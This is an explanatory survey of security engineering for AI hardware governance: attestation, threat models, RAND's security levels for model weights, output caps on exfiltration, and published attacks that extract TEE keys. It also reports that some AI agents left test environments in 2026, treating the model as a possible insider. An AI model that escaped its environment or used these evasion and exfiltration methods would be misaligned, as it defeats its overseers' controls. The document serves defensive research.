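# Security engineering and cryptography for AI verification and hardware governance research

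## What is to be verified, and who might cheat?

Security engineering is the practice of building systems that keep working when someone tries to make them fail. Cryptography, one of its main tools, is the mathematics of keeping data secret and showing that it is genuine. Researchers who study how governments might oversee artificial intelligence now depend on both, because many of their proposals concern machines that someone else houses and controls.

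Most of these proposals focus on AI chips, the processors built for training or running AI models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual reasons: large training runs need physical sites that use a lot of power, states can restrict who buys advanced chips, and anyone with the right access can count the operations a chip performs. Ansari also complains that policy writers rarely ask whether engineers could build the mechanisms they propose, and that hardware engineers rarely write about governance.

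Four tasks in this field require security knowledge. One is protecting model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. The research organisation RAND treats weights as an AI company's most critical asset, because a thief who copies them gets the product of all the data, algorithms and computing used to make them, and can then use the model with almost no restrictions.

Another task is locating chips. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, but exporters and the Commerce Department had no reliable way to know who held a chip once it had left the country, according to *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The paper proposed that servers in known locations exchange short signals with each chip and use the delay to calculate the chip's maximum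 possible distance.

Some researchers want to go further and build rules into the hardware. They use the term hardware-enabled mechanism for any function in a chip or its surrounding hardware that reports on or restricts how the chip is used. A report by CNAS (2024) described operating licences, under which a security module on the chip would make the chip's functioning depend on a key that the manufacturer or a regulator periodically renews. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a separate "guarantee processor" inside a tamper-proof enclosure. It would monitor the AI chip and could enforce a set of rules that either the owner alone or a group of states could change.

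The remaining task is checking claims about computation. US Executive Order 14110 required developers to report any AI system trained with more than 10^26 operations (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*), but a later order revoked it in January 2025. The EU's AI Act attaches extra duties to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Ansari found that such regimes rely on developers' self-reported figures, and that no jurisdiction surveyed had an independent technical means of checking them.

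Suppose a cloud company tells a regulator, "These 10,000 chips in Malaysia were not used to train any model above 10^26 operations." The company is the prover, which makes the claim and may be lying, and the regulator is the verifier, which checks it.

### Hashes, signatures and attestation

A hash function turns data of any length, from a single word to a whole model, into a short string of fixed length called a hash. The widely used SHA-256 produces a hash of 256 bits. The same input always gives the same hash, changing one bit of the input gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. If the company gives the regulator a hash of its training log today, it cannot alter the log and pass it off as the original next year, because the altered log would have a different hash.

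Used in this way, the hash is a commitment, a short value that fixes data without revealing it. If the data is easy to guess, though, the regulator can hash every candidate and see which one matches, so a careful prover mixes in a long random value and discloses it only when revealing the data. Commitments also make spot checks easy. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues describe a prover who commits to many pieces of data and then opens only the few that the verifier picks. If 1 per cent of the company's records are false and the regulator opens 300 at random, the chance of missing every false one is 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent, provided the regulator can recognise any false record it opens.

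A digital signature ties a message to its signer. The signer uses a secret private key to compute the signature, and anyone with the matching public key can check that it belongs to the message. Forging a signature without the private key is infeasible. A chip can hold its own private key and sign messages with it. A valid signature proves only that something holding the key signed those exact bytes. The message may still be false, and if someone has copied the key out of the chip, a different machine may have signed it.

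The message may also be old. A company could record a chip's signed statement that it is running approved software and replay it for years. To prevent this, the verifier sends a challenge containing a nonce, a random number used only once, and accepts only a signed response that includes the same number. Nobody could have known the number beforehand, so the signature must be newer than the challenge. This exchange, called challenge and response, shows that the verifier is currently in contact with a holder of the key, but it doesn't by itself show what software the chip is running.

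Verifying a device's software starts with its firmware, the low-level code that runs the device beneath the user's programs. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes two protections for firmware. With secure boot, a chip runs only firmware signed by the manufacturer. Rollback protection stores a version number in secure memory so that an operator cannot reinstall an old release with a known vulnerability.

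Each of these checks relies on an earlier one, and the first relies on the root of trust, a small piece of hardware and its secret key. Ansari reports that Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has keys fused into it during manufacture. When the chip powers on, the root checks the signature on the first piece of firmware, that firmware checks the next piece, and so on. An error in the root undermines every later check, and if the error is in the silicon, an update may not be able to fix it.

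Remote attestation combines all these parts into a signed report by which a device tells a distant verifier its identity and the software it has loaded:

1. The regulator sends a nonce.
2. The chip computes hashes of its firmware and software and signs a report containing the nonce, its identity and those hashes.
3. The regulator checks the signature against a certificate, in which the manufacturer vouches that this public key belongs to a genuine chip.
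4. The regulator compares the hashes with a list of versions that it has approved.

The attestation report often concerns a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area meant to keep code and data safe from the machine's operator. The regulator still has to trust the manufacturer's certificates and believe that the private key never left the chip. It also needs reason to think that the approved software does what its developers promised, since a hash identifies a program but doesn't show what the program does.

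### Threat models, and how the operator changes sides

Whether such a report is good enough depends on who might want to forge it. Security engineers work this out in a threat model, which should specify the asset being protected, the attacker, the attacker's access (such as a network connection or physical possession of the chip), the attacker's money, staff and time, and the failures the defender will accept. Beginners tend to leave out the acceptable failures. Without them, a designer cannot tell when a system is secure enough, because an attacker with enough resources can break any system.

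Whether the operator of a data centre is a defender or a potential attacker depends on the task. A developer guarding its own model weights chooses the locks, vets the staff and wants the alarms to work. When hardware enforces a rule on that same developer, the developer may be the attacker, and it still controls access to the building.

| | Protecting model weights | Enforcing a rule on the operator |
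|---|---|---|
| Asset | A secret file | The chips' compliance with the rule |
| Attacker | Spies, criminals, rogue employees | The operator, perhaps with a state behind it |
| Access | Whatever the attacker can steal or sneak into | Full and lawful physical possession |
| Scale the attacker needs | Possibly a single device | Possibly thousands or millions of devices |
| Acceptable failure | Hardly any, since nobody can recall a copied file | Some, since a few altered chips can train little |

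Petrie and Aarne note that compromising one device might be enough to extract sensitive data, while evading a licensing scheme might mean modifying thousands or millions of chips. An attacker trying to evade on-chip rules thus has far better access but much more work to do. That extra work protects the rules only while each chip takes fresh effort to modify. Suppose 10,000 chips all run firmware with the same flaw. A skilled team may need a year to find the flaw, but using it on the last chip takes no more effort than installing software. An attack that is hard to find but easy to repeat on every device of the same design is a reusable break.

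Operators have their own threat models, in which the verifier is the danger. Petrie and Aarne consider a state that plants a backdoor in the governance hardware to shut down a rival's chips or introduce subtle errors into their work, and they compare this to Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. Harack and colleagues expect armed forces to object to any scheme that tells a verifier where all their chips are. A prover that obeys the rule can therefore still have good reasons to resist inspection.

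### Three tiers of attacker

Ansari argues that governance papers treat "tamper-proof" as a yes-or-no property, and sorts attackers into tiers. One tier is commercial actors, who want to avoid licence costs or reporting duties. Their realistic attacks are mostly on logic: altering firmware where secure boot is weak, reshaping a workload so that a classifier mislabels it, or exploiting a mistake in the code that checks licences. Signed firmware and a sound root of trust can in principle counter these attacks.

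Well-resourced non-state groups in permissive countries can also mount selective physical attacks. They might measure a chip's power use or emissions to recover a key (a side-channel attack), or disturb its voltage while it checks a licence (fault injection). Equipment for both is on the market. Nation states have laboratories that can open a chip's package, probe its wiring and edit its circuits with a focused ion beam. Ansari thinks it economically implausible that even a state would do this to thousands of chips one by one, and worries more about a backdoor inserted during design or manufacture, which would reach an entire production run.

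That reassurance about states doesn't hold for every asset. Ansari has on-chip rules in mind, but a state that wants a copy of the weights does not need scale, and slow laboratory work on one machine might be enough. Even for rules, Petrie and Aarne are less reassured. They imagine a state that openly abandons a treaty, sets thousands of experts to look for flaws, and turns whatever they find into a routine for its whole fleet. Both positions are judgements, not measurements, and they are compatible if the risk depends on what the laboratory work yields, since a key unique to one chip gives access only to that chip, while a design flaw or a secret shared by all the chips gives access to all of them.

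Current hardware is a weak starting point. CNAS warned in December 2024 that designers of commercial security mechanisms do not usually plan for a well-resourced attacker who has physical possession of the device. According to Ansari, the H100's protections are meant to keep customers of a shared cloud apart from one another.

Attackers differ in how much they mind getting caught as well as in their resources. A covert adversary cheats only where it expects to escape notice, while an overt one breaks the rules openly. Petrie and Aarne put companies under domestic regulation in the covert group. Fear of whistleblowers keeps the conspiracy small, and any chips the company alters must either survive a random inspection or be few enough to report as lost. A small conspiracy can still involve dozens of employees, as it did in the Volkswagen emissions fraud, which they give as a precedent. A state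 that cheats covertly on a treaty might assign hundreds of specialists to the work, and it may have helped to design the verification hardware.

### Preventing a breach and detecting one

Against a covert adversary, detection can do much of the work of prevention. Verification serves to detect violations, to deter parties who expect detection, and to let honest parties demonstrate their compliance, as Harack and colleagues set out. The deterrent part has a simple arithmetic. Let cheating bring a gain G if it goes unnoticed and a loss L if it comes to light, and let p be the probability of detection. On average, cheating pays only if

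(1 − p) × G > p × L.

If the loss from being caught is nine times the gain from cheating, a verifier that catches slightly more than one violation in ten makes cheating a bad bet. This assumes that discovery leads to a penalty, which depends on politics, not engineering.

For this reason, Petrie and Aarne hold that a tamper-evident enclosure, one that shows if someone has opened it, is enough when the aim is to verify what chips have done. Ansari reaches the same standard by analogy with the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors look for evidence of diversion but have no power to switch off a reactor.

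Detection does little against an overt adversary, who is not trying to hide the violation. If a state promises today that its chips will obey a rule in five years, the hardware has to make that promise hard to break, so Petrie and Aarne call for a tamper-responding enclosure that permanently disables the chip before an attacker gets through. Detection also does little against the theft of model weights, because a developer who is alerted after the weights are copied learns only that a copy exists.

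Petrie and Aarne argue that security is sufficient when most actors, in most circumstances, would lose more than they gain by circumventing it. The principle is sensible, but their precedent, the Biological Weapons Convention, is a poor one, because the treaty has no standing inspection regime and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme after joining it. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's missile sites, supports the principle better. Harack and colleagues cite Secretary of State George Shultz's 1988 testimony that absolute verification does not exist, but that the treaty's successive layers of procedure were good enough.

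### The 10,000 chips, taken apart

The company's one sentence to the regulator contains several claims, and evidence for one of them is seldom evidence for the others.

"These 10,000 chips" is a claim about identity. The regulator needs to know that 10,000 signed replies come from 10,000 genuine chips and not from one computer with a file of copied keys. Harack and colleagues discuss a registry that would list each chip's unique identifier and owner. If the registry updates itself over the internet, each chip probably needs a private key. They suggest that if occasional visits are enough, adhesive glitter and a photograph might work, since the random pattern of the flakes is hard to reproduce.

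A claim that chips are in Malaysia holds only for a particular time. CNAS recounts a reported case in which a smuggler set up a Malaysian shell company, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller and installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, then shipped them to China. An inspector who visited before they left would have found real chips in the declared place.

The sentence does not say whether the inventory is complete, and without that the rest is of little use. The company may own other chips that it has not declared, and one training run can span several sites. Ansari notes that start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections, though it is unclear whether such methods can keep up with the largest runs. Harack and colleagues make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that they can. In that case, even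 a flawless record from the 10,000 chips would not show whether they had done half of a forbidden run while chips elsewhere did the other half. Verifiers can easily confirm that a declared chip exists, but it is very hard to show that there are no undeclared ones, so they work from declarations and search separately for omissions, for instance with satellite images or intelligence sources.

"Trained no model above 10^26 operations" is a claim about workload. It too is negative, but here the verifier can exploit the fact that a known set of chips has a finite capacity. Assume that each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. The figure is a round assumption; real rates vary with the chip, the numerical precision and the quality of the software. Then:

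10,000 × 4 × 10^14 = 4 × 10^18 operations a second

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^18) = 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 290 days

If the company switched the cluster on six months ago, its chips alone cannot have reached the limit of 10^26 operations, and the regulator can accept this without examining any workloads. Over a full year the chips could perform about 1.26 × 10^26 operations, so the company would have to show that roughly a fifth of that capacity stood idle or went to other work. Over two years the share rises to about 60 per cent. Harack and colleagues state the general principle that the more of a finite input the prover accounts for, the less is left for undeclared uses.

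The 290-day estimate depends on its assumptions. A second, hidden cluster of the same size would cut it to 145 days, and so would chips twice as fast as assumed. The word "trained" also needs a definition. If the company imports a model on which somebody else has already spent 9 × 10^25 operations, the chips in Malaysia need to add only 10^25, which takes them 29 days. Ansari lists similar ways around a threshold, including distillation, in which a developer uses a large model to train a smaller one that has much of its ability. Whoever writes the rule has to decide which of these operations count towards the 10^26 before engineers can design a chip to report them.

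## What does it take to keep model weights from being stolen?

A thief who steals a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can't run the model without chips and its architecture, the plan of how those numbers fit together. Neither is much of an obstacle. In 2024 RAND put the cost of running a frontier model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one), compared with a reported $78 million to train GPT-4. RAND also thought a thief might infer the architecture from the structure of the weights.

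Developers need many copies of a model's weights. During training, the weights are in the memory of thousands of chips, and the developer regularly saves a snapshot in case a machine fails. Researchers load the model to fine-tune it or study its inner workings, staff use it internally, every data centre that serves customers needs a copy, and some customers run the model on their own premises. A thief needs only one of these copies. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its day leaked permanently. Its examples are Meta's language model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024.

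### How thieves get in

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a RAND report by Sella Nevo and colleagues, lists 38 ways to steal weights, in nine categories. The researchers found that attackers had already used the vast majority of them against real systems.

Many of the attacks that could steal model weights would work against any company. An attacker can trick an employee into giving up a password, or exploit a flaw in software on the employee's computer. The breach of the password manager LastPass began with a flaw in an outdated media program on an employee's personal computer. The program's vendor had fixed the flaw more than two years earlier. Richer attackers also collect zero-days, which are flaws that the vendor does not yet know about.

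Attackers can also get in through suppliers. AI developers build on large open-source libraries, and in December 2022 someone compromised a component that PyTorch, one of the most popular, depends on. An attacker with physical access has other options, such as a $180 USB cable that RAND says gives full remote control of a device. Side-channel attacks can work even on a computer with no network connection, though the experts RAND consulted disagreed sharply about how practical they are. An attacker can also train another model to imitate the original from its answers, without stealing the weights.

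Those experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk. A foreign intelligence officer can try to recruit an engineer who is worried about the pace of AI by posing as a campaigner who wants to slow it down.

Strong defenses against one method of theft do not make up for weak defenses against another, because an attacker can bribe an engineer to steal the weights even if the developer's software has no flaws.

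### RAND's five security levels

Nevo and colleagues interviewed 32 experts, including 14 staff of frontier AI companies and six government security specialists. They sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill. With experts' help, they then scored each attack method from 1 to 5 for how likely each class would be to succeed with it in a single operation against an average technology company. A defence generally belongs to the lowest security level (SL) whose attackers scored above 1 for the method it blocks. Eight methods scored 1 for the three weakest classes and higher for state agencies, so a company that plans only for criminals may never consider those methods.

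| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, outside penetration tests |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | A few central copies, interfaces that hinder copying |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | Hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing |
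| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, armed guards |

The higher levels also require more layers of defence, with two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Each layer should hold even if all the others fail.

These levels rest on expert judgement, which is less reliable for the higher ones. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2. Above that, some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

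### Fewer copies and fewer hands

The defender's first job is to find every copy of the weights and delete the unnecessary ones. At SL3, the weights are stored in a few centrally managed places, and researchers cannot make their own copies. Several people, including a senior executive, must approve any full copy. RAND suggests that no more than 20 people be able to make copies and no more than 50 have direct access on an isolated network. Some of its experts wanted to cut access to the low tens, but others saw no need to go that far.

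Two-person authorization protects the code around the weights by requiring a second person to approve any change before it takes effect. This stops a lone insider or a thief with one stolen login. A thief who controls two employees' computers could still propose and approve a change overnight, so SL4 adds a delay of at least 24 hours in which other staff can notice and object. The rule also fails if the software has a "force submit" option or if someone can edit the files directly.

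Most people who use model weights never need to read them, so a hardened interface can let them use the weights without direct access. A customer can send and receive text. A researcher can fine-tune the model through two narrow functions, one that passes data forward through the model and another that passes error signals back. Such interfaces are hard to design because even a function that returns a single weight could expose the whole model if a program calls it a trillion times. Many popular tools for debugging and interpretability need full access to the weights, so their users would have to work in an isolated room or accept a strict quota on how much data they take out.

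### Encryption while the model runs

Ordinary encryption protects stored weights, but a chip has to decrypt them before it can compute with them. Confidential computing, the commercial use of trusted execution environments (TEEs), keeps the decrypted weights inside protected hardware. In RAND's recommended setup, the TEE generates the decryption key and never releases it. The TEE runs only signed, audited code, which decrypts the weights, computes an answer and outputs only the answer.

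The slowdown from confidential computing has become modest. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same workloads with and without protection on a server with eight Nvidia B200 chips. Well-configured models lost about 1 to 3 per cent of their output speed, and training lost 10 to 13 per cent. Some standard software set-ups lost 30 to 40 per cent. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this market, and they did not test whether the protection is secure.

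Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) point out in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* that commercial threat models for these chips exclude physical attacks. They describe another gap, in which an attacker leaks the weights through a sequence of individually authorised operations.

### Limits on outgoing data

A thief who doesn't carry the weights out of the building has to send them over a network. Because the file is so large, a cap on outgoing data slows the theft however the thief got in. A model with one trillion parameters at 8 bits (one byte) each takes up about 1 TB, or 1,000 GB. If the thief can send out 1 GB a day unnoticed, the theft takes about 1,000 days, by which time the model may be obsolete. At 100 GB a day, it takes about 10 days.

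Compression weakens this defence. Models still work fairly well when compressed to 4 bits per parameter, and if a model is made up of many specialised parts, a thief might be content with some of them. RAND therefore advises defenders to assume that a model's useful size is at most a tenth of its size in memory.

| What the thief needs | Size | At 1 GB a day | At 100 GB a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| All parameters at 8 bits | 1,000 GB | 1,000 days | 10 days |
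| All parameters at 4 bits | 500 GB | 500 days | 5 days |
| A tenfold smaller version | 100 GB | 100 days | 1 day |

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) argues that a thief can also compress a model more aggressively than an ordinary user, because the thief can spend weeks restoring it afterwards, while the user needs it to run quickly. The paper suggests that such compression could shorten some thefts from months to days.

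The cap has to apply to total output across all accounts and machines. One of RAND's examples gives each approved researcher 1 GB of output a month and allows, say, 50 accounts. One corrupt researcher would need more than 80 years to remove a 1 TB file. A thief who controlled all 50 accounts could take 50 GB a month, enough to remove the whole file in 20 months or the tenfold smaller version in two. Compromised servers pose the same problem, since 10,000 of them could leak the file by sending out only 100 MB each.

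For SL4, RAND suggests capping total outflow at about 5 per cent of the size of the weights per year. Hardware should enforce the cap, for example with cables of limited bandwidth, so that a thief who takes over the software cannot remove it. For the 1 TB model, the cap is 50 GB a year, so even the smaller version would take two years to steal.

A busy public service cannot keep its output under 50 GB a year, because its customers may receive hundreds of gigabytes a day. Any cap high enough to allow that traffic also leaves room for stolen weights. A thief who controls the server can use steganography to hide the weights inside ordinary-looking answers. RAND's experts argued heatedly over output limits. Some thought they were extremely useful and easy to accommodate, while others thought they were ineffective and would ruin legitimate use.

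*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking the model's answers as well as counting them. A language model computes a probability for each possible next token, then draws one using randomness generated from a number called a seed. A second, isolated server with the same model, prompt and seed should therefore pick almost exactly the same tokens. If a thief has altered some tokens to carry hidden data, the second server's calculations will show that those tokens were improbable. Small differences in how chips do arithmetic prevent a perfect match, so a careful thief can still hide some data in changes that those differences could explain.

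In tests on a 30-billion-parameter model, the slack let less than 0.5 per cent of the traffic carry stolen data. Rinberg and colleagues calculate that stealing a 1 TB model from a service that sends out about 1 TB a day would take more than 200 days instead of about one. Compression would also shorten the theft here. If a tenth of the data is enough, 200 days become 20. Their method also does not protect the weights if the model is working as intended and its own answers reveal them.

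### Towards the highest level

Thiergart and colleagues lead the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project founded in March 2025. It aims for AI developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it in place within six months of deciding to. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* calls for a national effort with the same goal. The task force's first draft standard, from March 2026, assumes an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. It focuses on measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings and new chip features.

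The draft deals with the problem of legitimate traffic largely by not offering the model to the public. Its main use case is a company whose most valuable model does AI research in-house. The company's secure network has no outside connections, and the weights stay in "weight enclaves" within it, each inside a single building. Hardware limits how much data can leave an enclave, and staff can save bandwidth by discarding the model's intermediate reasoning and sending out only results. The authors say this limit assumes that the weights are much larger than the outputs the company needs, and that the company will need other controls if this stops being true.

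The draft's requirements would be hard to meet. Training runs that span several sites exchange huge amounts of data, and anything above the cap has to travel between enclaves on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues concede that such training may be infeasible. They also doubt that a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help.

Some AI agents left their test environments in 2026, which makes the model itself a possible insider. The draft identifies this threat but leaves it largely to later versions.

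### What developers promise, and who checks

Several developers have published policies that promise tighter security as their models become more dangerous. RAND observed in 2024 that these policies described security as critical but did not yet include concrete plans for it. A later RAND report, on protecting the research ideas behind AI models, says only that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures for the lower security levels. Senior security officers from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the SL5 draft, but their involvement is not evidence that either company meets the standard.

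RAND did not design its levels as a compliance regime, so a company that claims to have reached SL3 may have assessed itself. The SL3 benchmark does require an elite outside team to try to break in after receiving the system's design, its code and an employee's login. Developers have a good reason to keep the results private, since a list of weaknesses would help thieves. But unless they let a trusted outsider report at least whether they passed, the public can't check their claims.

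### What carries over to governance hardware

Much of what people learn from protecting weights also applies to governance hardware, because both require threat models, roots of trust, signed code, attestation, encrypted links between chips, and chips that erase their secrets when someone opens them. Longview Philanthropy, a grant-maker, invited proposals for rate limiters to protect weights in the same funding call as location checks and operating licences for chips. It noted that a basic limiter is easy to build in software but hard to secure against a determined attacker.

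Many of the other measures work only if the defender operates the facility. Two-person authorization is useless against an operator who employs both people, and staff vetting, guards and access logs fail for the same reason. A cable with limited bandwidth protects the weights because the developer wants it there, but an operator trying to evade a rule could replace it.

Secrecy also transfers poorly to hardware governance. At SL4, RAND recommends that developers treat details of their weight security as sensitive and hide some monitoring systems from most employees. But the owner of a governed chip may demand to see its design out of concern about backdoors. Since the owner is also the most likely attacker, the chip has to remain secure even after the owner has studied it.

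The draft's approach to suppliers may be more useful. Thiergart and colleagues require data traveling between secure sites to pass through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the data. Rival states could adapt this by each supplying a monitoring device and accepting a result only when the two devices agree.

Tamper protection is harder to transfer from weight security to chip governance, though both need it. In the SL5 draft, an intruder has to get past guards, locked entrances and a shielded rack before reaching the chip. A governed chip has no such layers between it and its operator, so it has to rely on its own defences.

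## What can a trusted execution environment prove to an outsider?

Nvidia's recent data-centre GPUs, and the server processors that work alongside them, already contain trusted execution environments (TEEs) that support remote attestation.

The technology comes from cloud computing. A cloud customer usually rents a virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a physical server with others. A program called the hypervisor manages the virtual machines and can normally read everything inside them. In a confidential virtual machine, the processor encrypts the memory with a key that the hypervisor never receives. Intel sells this feature as TDX and AMD as SEV-SNP. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) explains that Nvidia's GPUs cannot provide confidential computing alone, so each GPU has to work with a confidential virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor.

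### One attestation from start to finish

Suppose the company with 10,000 chips in Malaysia has a server with an Intel processor and an Nvidia H100, and the regulator wants to know what program the server is running.

The process begins with a measured boot. As the hypervisor creates the confidential virtual machine, Intel's TDX module hashes the machine's starting contents. Processor registers then store hashes of the software that the virtual machine loads. The GPU boots separately, starting several small security processors one after another. These run only firmware that Nvidia has signed. Nvidia publishes little about these stages, so Gu and colleagues pieced them together from patents, driver code and experiments on an H100.

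Nvidia burns a device identity key into each GPU during manufacture. At start-up, the GPU combines a secret fused into the chip with hashes of its firmware to produce a second key, the attestation key, so different firmware gives a different key. The GPU uses the attestation key to sign a report with 64 records, each containing the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration.

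A program inside the confidential virtual machine verifies this report. It first follows a chain of five certificates that link the attestation key to the GPU's identity and the GPU's identity to Nvidia. The program uses its own copy of Nvidia's root certificate because a compromised driver could supply a false one. It also checks with an Nvidia server that every certificate in the chain is still valid. It then downloads Nvidia's signed list of correct hashes and compares them with the hashes in the report. If all the checks pass, the customer can set the GPU to a "ready" state and start work.

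The virtual machine and the GPU also need session keys to encrypt the data between them, since the operator can tap the connection. Published accounts differ on when they get these keys. Gu and colleagues, who traced the driver's code, found that the virtual machine and the GPU negotiate the keys while the GPU is starting up, before any attestation. Asad and Grunseid write that the GPU releases the keys only after attestation succeeds. On either account, the customer should hold back confidential data until attestation is complete.

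Only a program on the company's own server has checked the GPU. The regulator has no reason to trust that program yet, so it needs a second report, from the Intel processor. Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues describe the procedure in *Proof of Cloud* (2025). The regulator sends a nonce, which the virtual machine places in a 64-byte field of the report. A small protected program from Intel signs the report with a key that the processor's provisioning certification key has certified. Intel issues a certificate for the provisioning certification key. The regulator checks these signatures and compares the hash of the virtual machine with the hash of the one it approved.

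The Intel processor's report matters more for governance because it provides the regulator's evidence about the company's program. The GPU's report covers only the GPU's own firmware and settings.

### What the report leaves out

Together, the two reports are evidence that a genuine processor started a particular virtual machine and that the virtual machine is using a genuine GPU with approved firmware. They do not show what the program does. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead point out in *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) that the hardware reports the hash of a program with a backdoor as accurately as that of any other program. If the regulator approves an "operation counter" that misses half the operations, the attestation will still succeed every time. Before approving a hash, the regulator therefore has to study the source code, compile it and confirm that the result has that hash.

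An outsider also learns little about a particular training run from a hash of the loaded software. In *PAL\*M*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) fill part of this gap with a system that attests to individual operations, which they consider more practical than zero-knowledge proofs. It runs a job such as fine-tuning inside a TDX virtual machine with an H100, hashes the inputs and the resulting model, and includes those hashes in the signed report. A regulator could then confirm that a certain model came from a certain dataset without seeing either.

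Large datasets do not fit in protected memory, and training programs read them in random order. PAL\*M therefore hashes each record as the program reads it and combines the hashes so that the result does not depend on their order. This added less than 11 per cent overhead to common operations. However, PAL\*M can only attest to jobs that a company chooses to run inside it, so a company can hide a training run by running it elsewhere.

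Neither kind of report shows where the machine is. An operator can also switch the machine off at any time, and TEEs are not designed to prevent this. A rule that depends on attestation therefore has to treat a missing report as a possible violation.

The regulator also has to trust hardware that it cannot fully inspect. Gu and colleagues put an H100 into confidential mode and scanned about 4.2 million register locations from outside. Of these, 1,042 still returned values, and no public document explains what most registers do. The team also found that commands between the processor and GPU are encrypted but some control information is not, so an operator could alter that information to reorder, repeat or drop commands. They reported these findings to Nvidia.

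### The performance cost

Performance overhead is no longer a strong objection to confidential computing. In Asad and Grunseid's tests on B200 chips, the output speed of MiniMax-M2.7, a language model with 229 billion parameters, fell by about 1.5 per cent on four GPUs and about 3 per cent on eight. On another workload, a single GPU with patched software slowed by less than 1 per cent. Training overhead was higher, at 10 to 13 per cent, in tests of two in-house models of about 41 and 43 billion parameters on eight GPUs.

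Under protection, the GPUs do arithmetic as fast as before, and the delay comes from communication. Each task the processor sends to a GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer to submit, because the two encrypt their control channel. In a synthetic test with 181 tasks per step, a program that submitted them one by one took 2.4 times as long under protection. When it submitted them as a single batch, protection added only 4 per cent to the time. This explains why some standard software slows down much more, and why better configuration removes most of the slowdown.

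Training is harder to speed up because the GPUs constantly exchange results, and confidential mode encrypts that traffic too. Asad and Grunseid tested only one server, so their figures do not measure how much confidential mode would slow a training run across thousands of chips. They also note that confidential mode disables Nvidia's detailed profiling of GPU tasks, which could leak protected data. A verifier who hoped to use this profiling to classify workloads would need another method.

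### Five attacks

Researchers have repeatedly broken the TEEs that these reports depend on. The table compares five attacks published between December 2024 and May 2026. Some of them target SGX, an older Intel TEE that protects part of a program instead of a whole virtual machine. The equipment price for BadRAM comes from SecurityWeek, the price for Battering RAM from KU Leuven (whose researchers helped develop the attack), the price for WireTap from Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025), and the price for TEE.fail from its discoverers.

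| Attack | Access needed | Equipment | What the attacker gained | Vendor response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM | Usually a chip on the memory module | $10 | Power to overwrite protected memory on AMD servers | AMD issued firmware fixes |
| Battering RAM | The motherboard | Under €50 | Read and write access to SGX memory, including attestation keys | Out of scope for Intel and AMD |
| WireTap | The memory connection | Up to $1,000 | SGX attestation keys | Out of scope for Intel |
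| TEE.fail | The memory connection and the operating system | Under $1,000 | Intel's provisioning certification key, and signing keys from an AMD virtual machine | Out of scope for Intel and AMD |
| EPYC Milan | Control of the server's software and firmware | None | The root secret behind AMD's attestation keys | AMD saw no need for action |

The BadRAM attack uses a memory module that misreports its size, so two addresses refer to the same memory location. According to AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing*, an attacker might not need physical access if the module does not lock its settings. AMD's fix checks for duplicate addresses when the server starts. It also adds a bit to the attestation report showing that the check ran, so a remote verifier can refuse machines without the fix.

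The same research team then developed Battering RAM. It places a small circuit board, called an interposer, between the processor and its memory, and creates the duplicate addresses after the start-up check has finished. This time AMD announced no fix, because the attack fell outside its published threat model (*SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, 2025). Intel likewise said that both Battering RAM and WireTap are outside the scope of its memory encryption's protection.

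WireTap and TEE.fail also use interposers, but only to observe memory traffic. They exploit the fact that current server processors always encrypt the same data at the same address to the same result. An observer who recognises repeated values can eventually work out a secret key without breaking the cipher. The Hacker News (2025) quotes WireTap's discoverers as saying that the stolen keys let an attacker "masquerade as genuine SGX hardware".

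Earlier work had put the cost of such eavesdropping at about $170,000. Chuang, Seto and colleagues report in their *Poster* on TEE.fail that they did it for under $1,000 with second-hand equipment. They took the provisioning certification key from an Intel machine whose software was fully up to date and which Intel's system rated as trusted. With that key they could sign any TDX report they liked. They also passed Nvidia's checks while running work with no protection, by presenting an attestation from a GPU in a different computer as their own. They did this without extracting a key from an Nvidia GPU.

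Vendors adopted the weaker encryption so they could protect more memory. The older SGX design for personal computers was stronger but could protect only 512 MB, while the server version can protect up to 1 TB. Chuang and colleagues say Intel told them that it cannot change the encryption on existing processors with an update.

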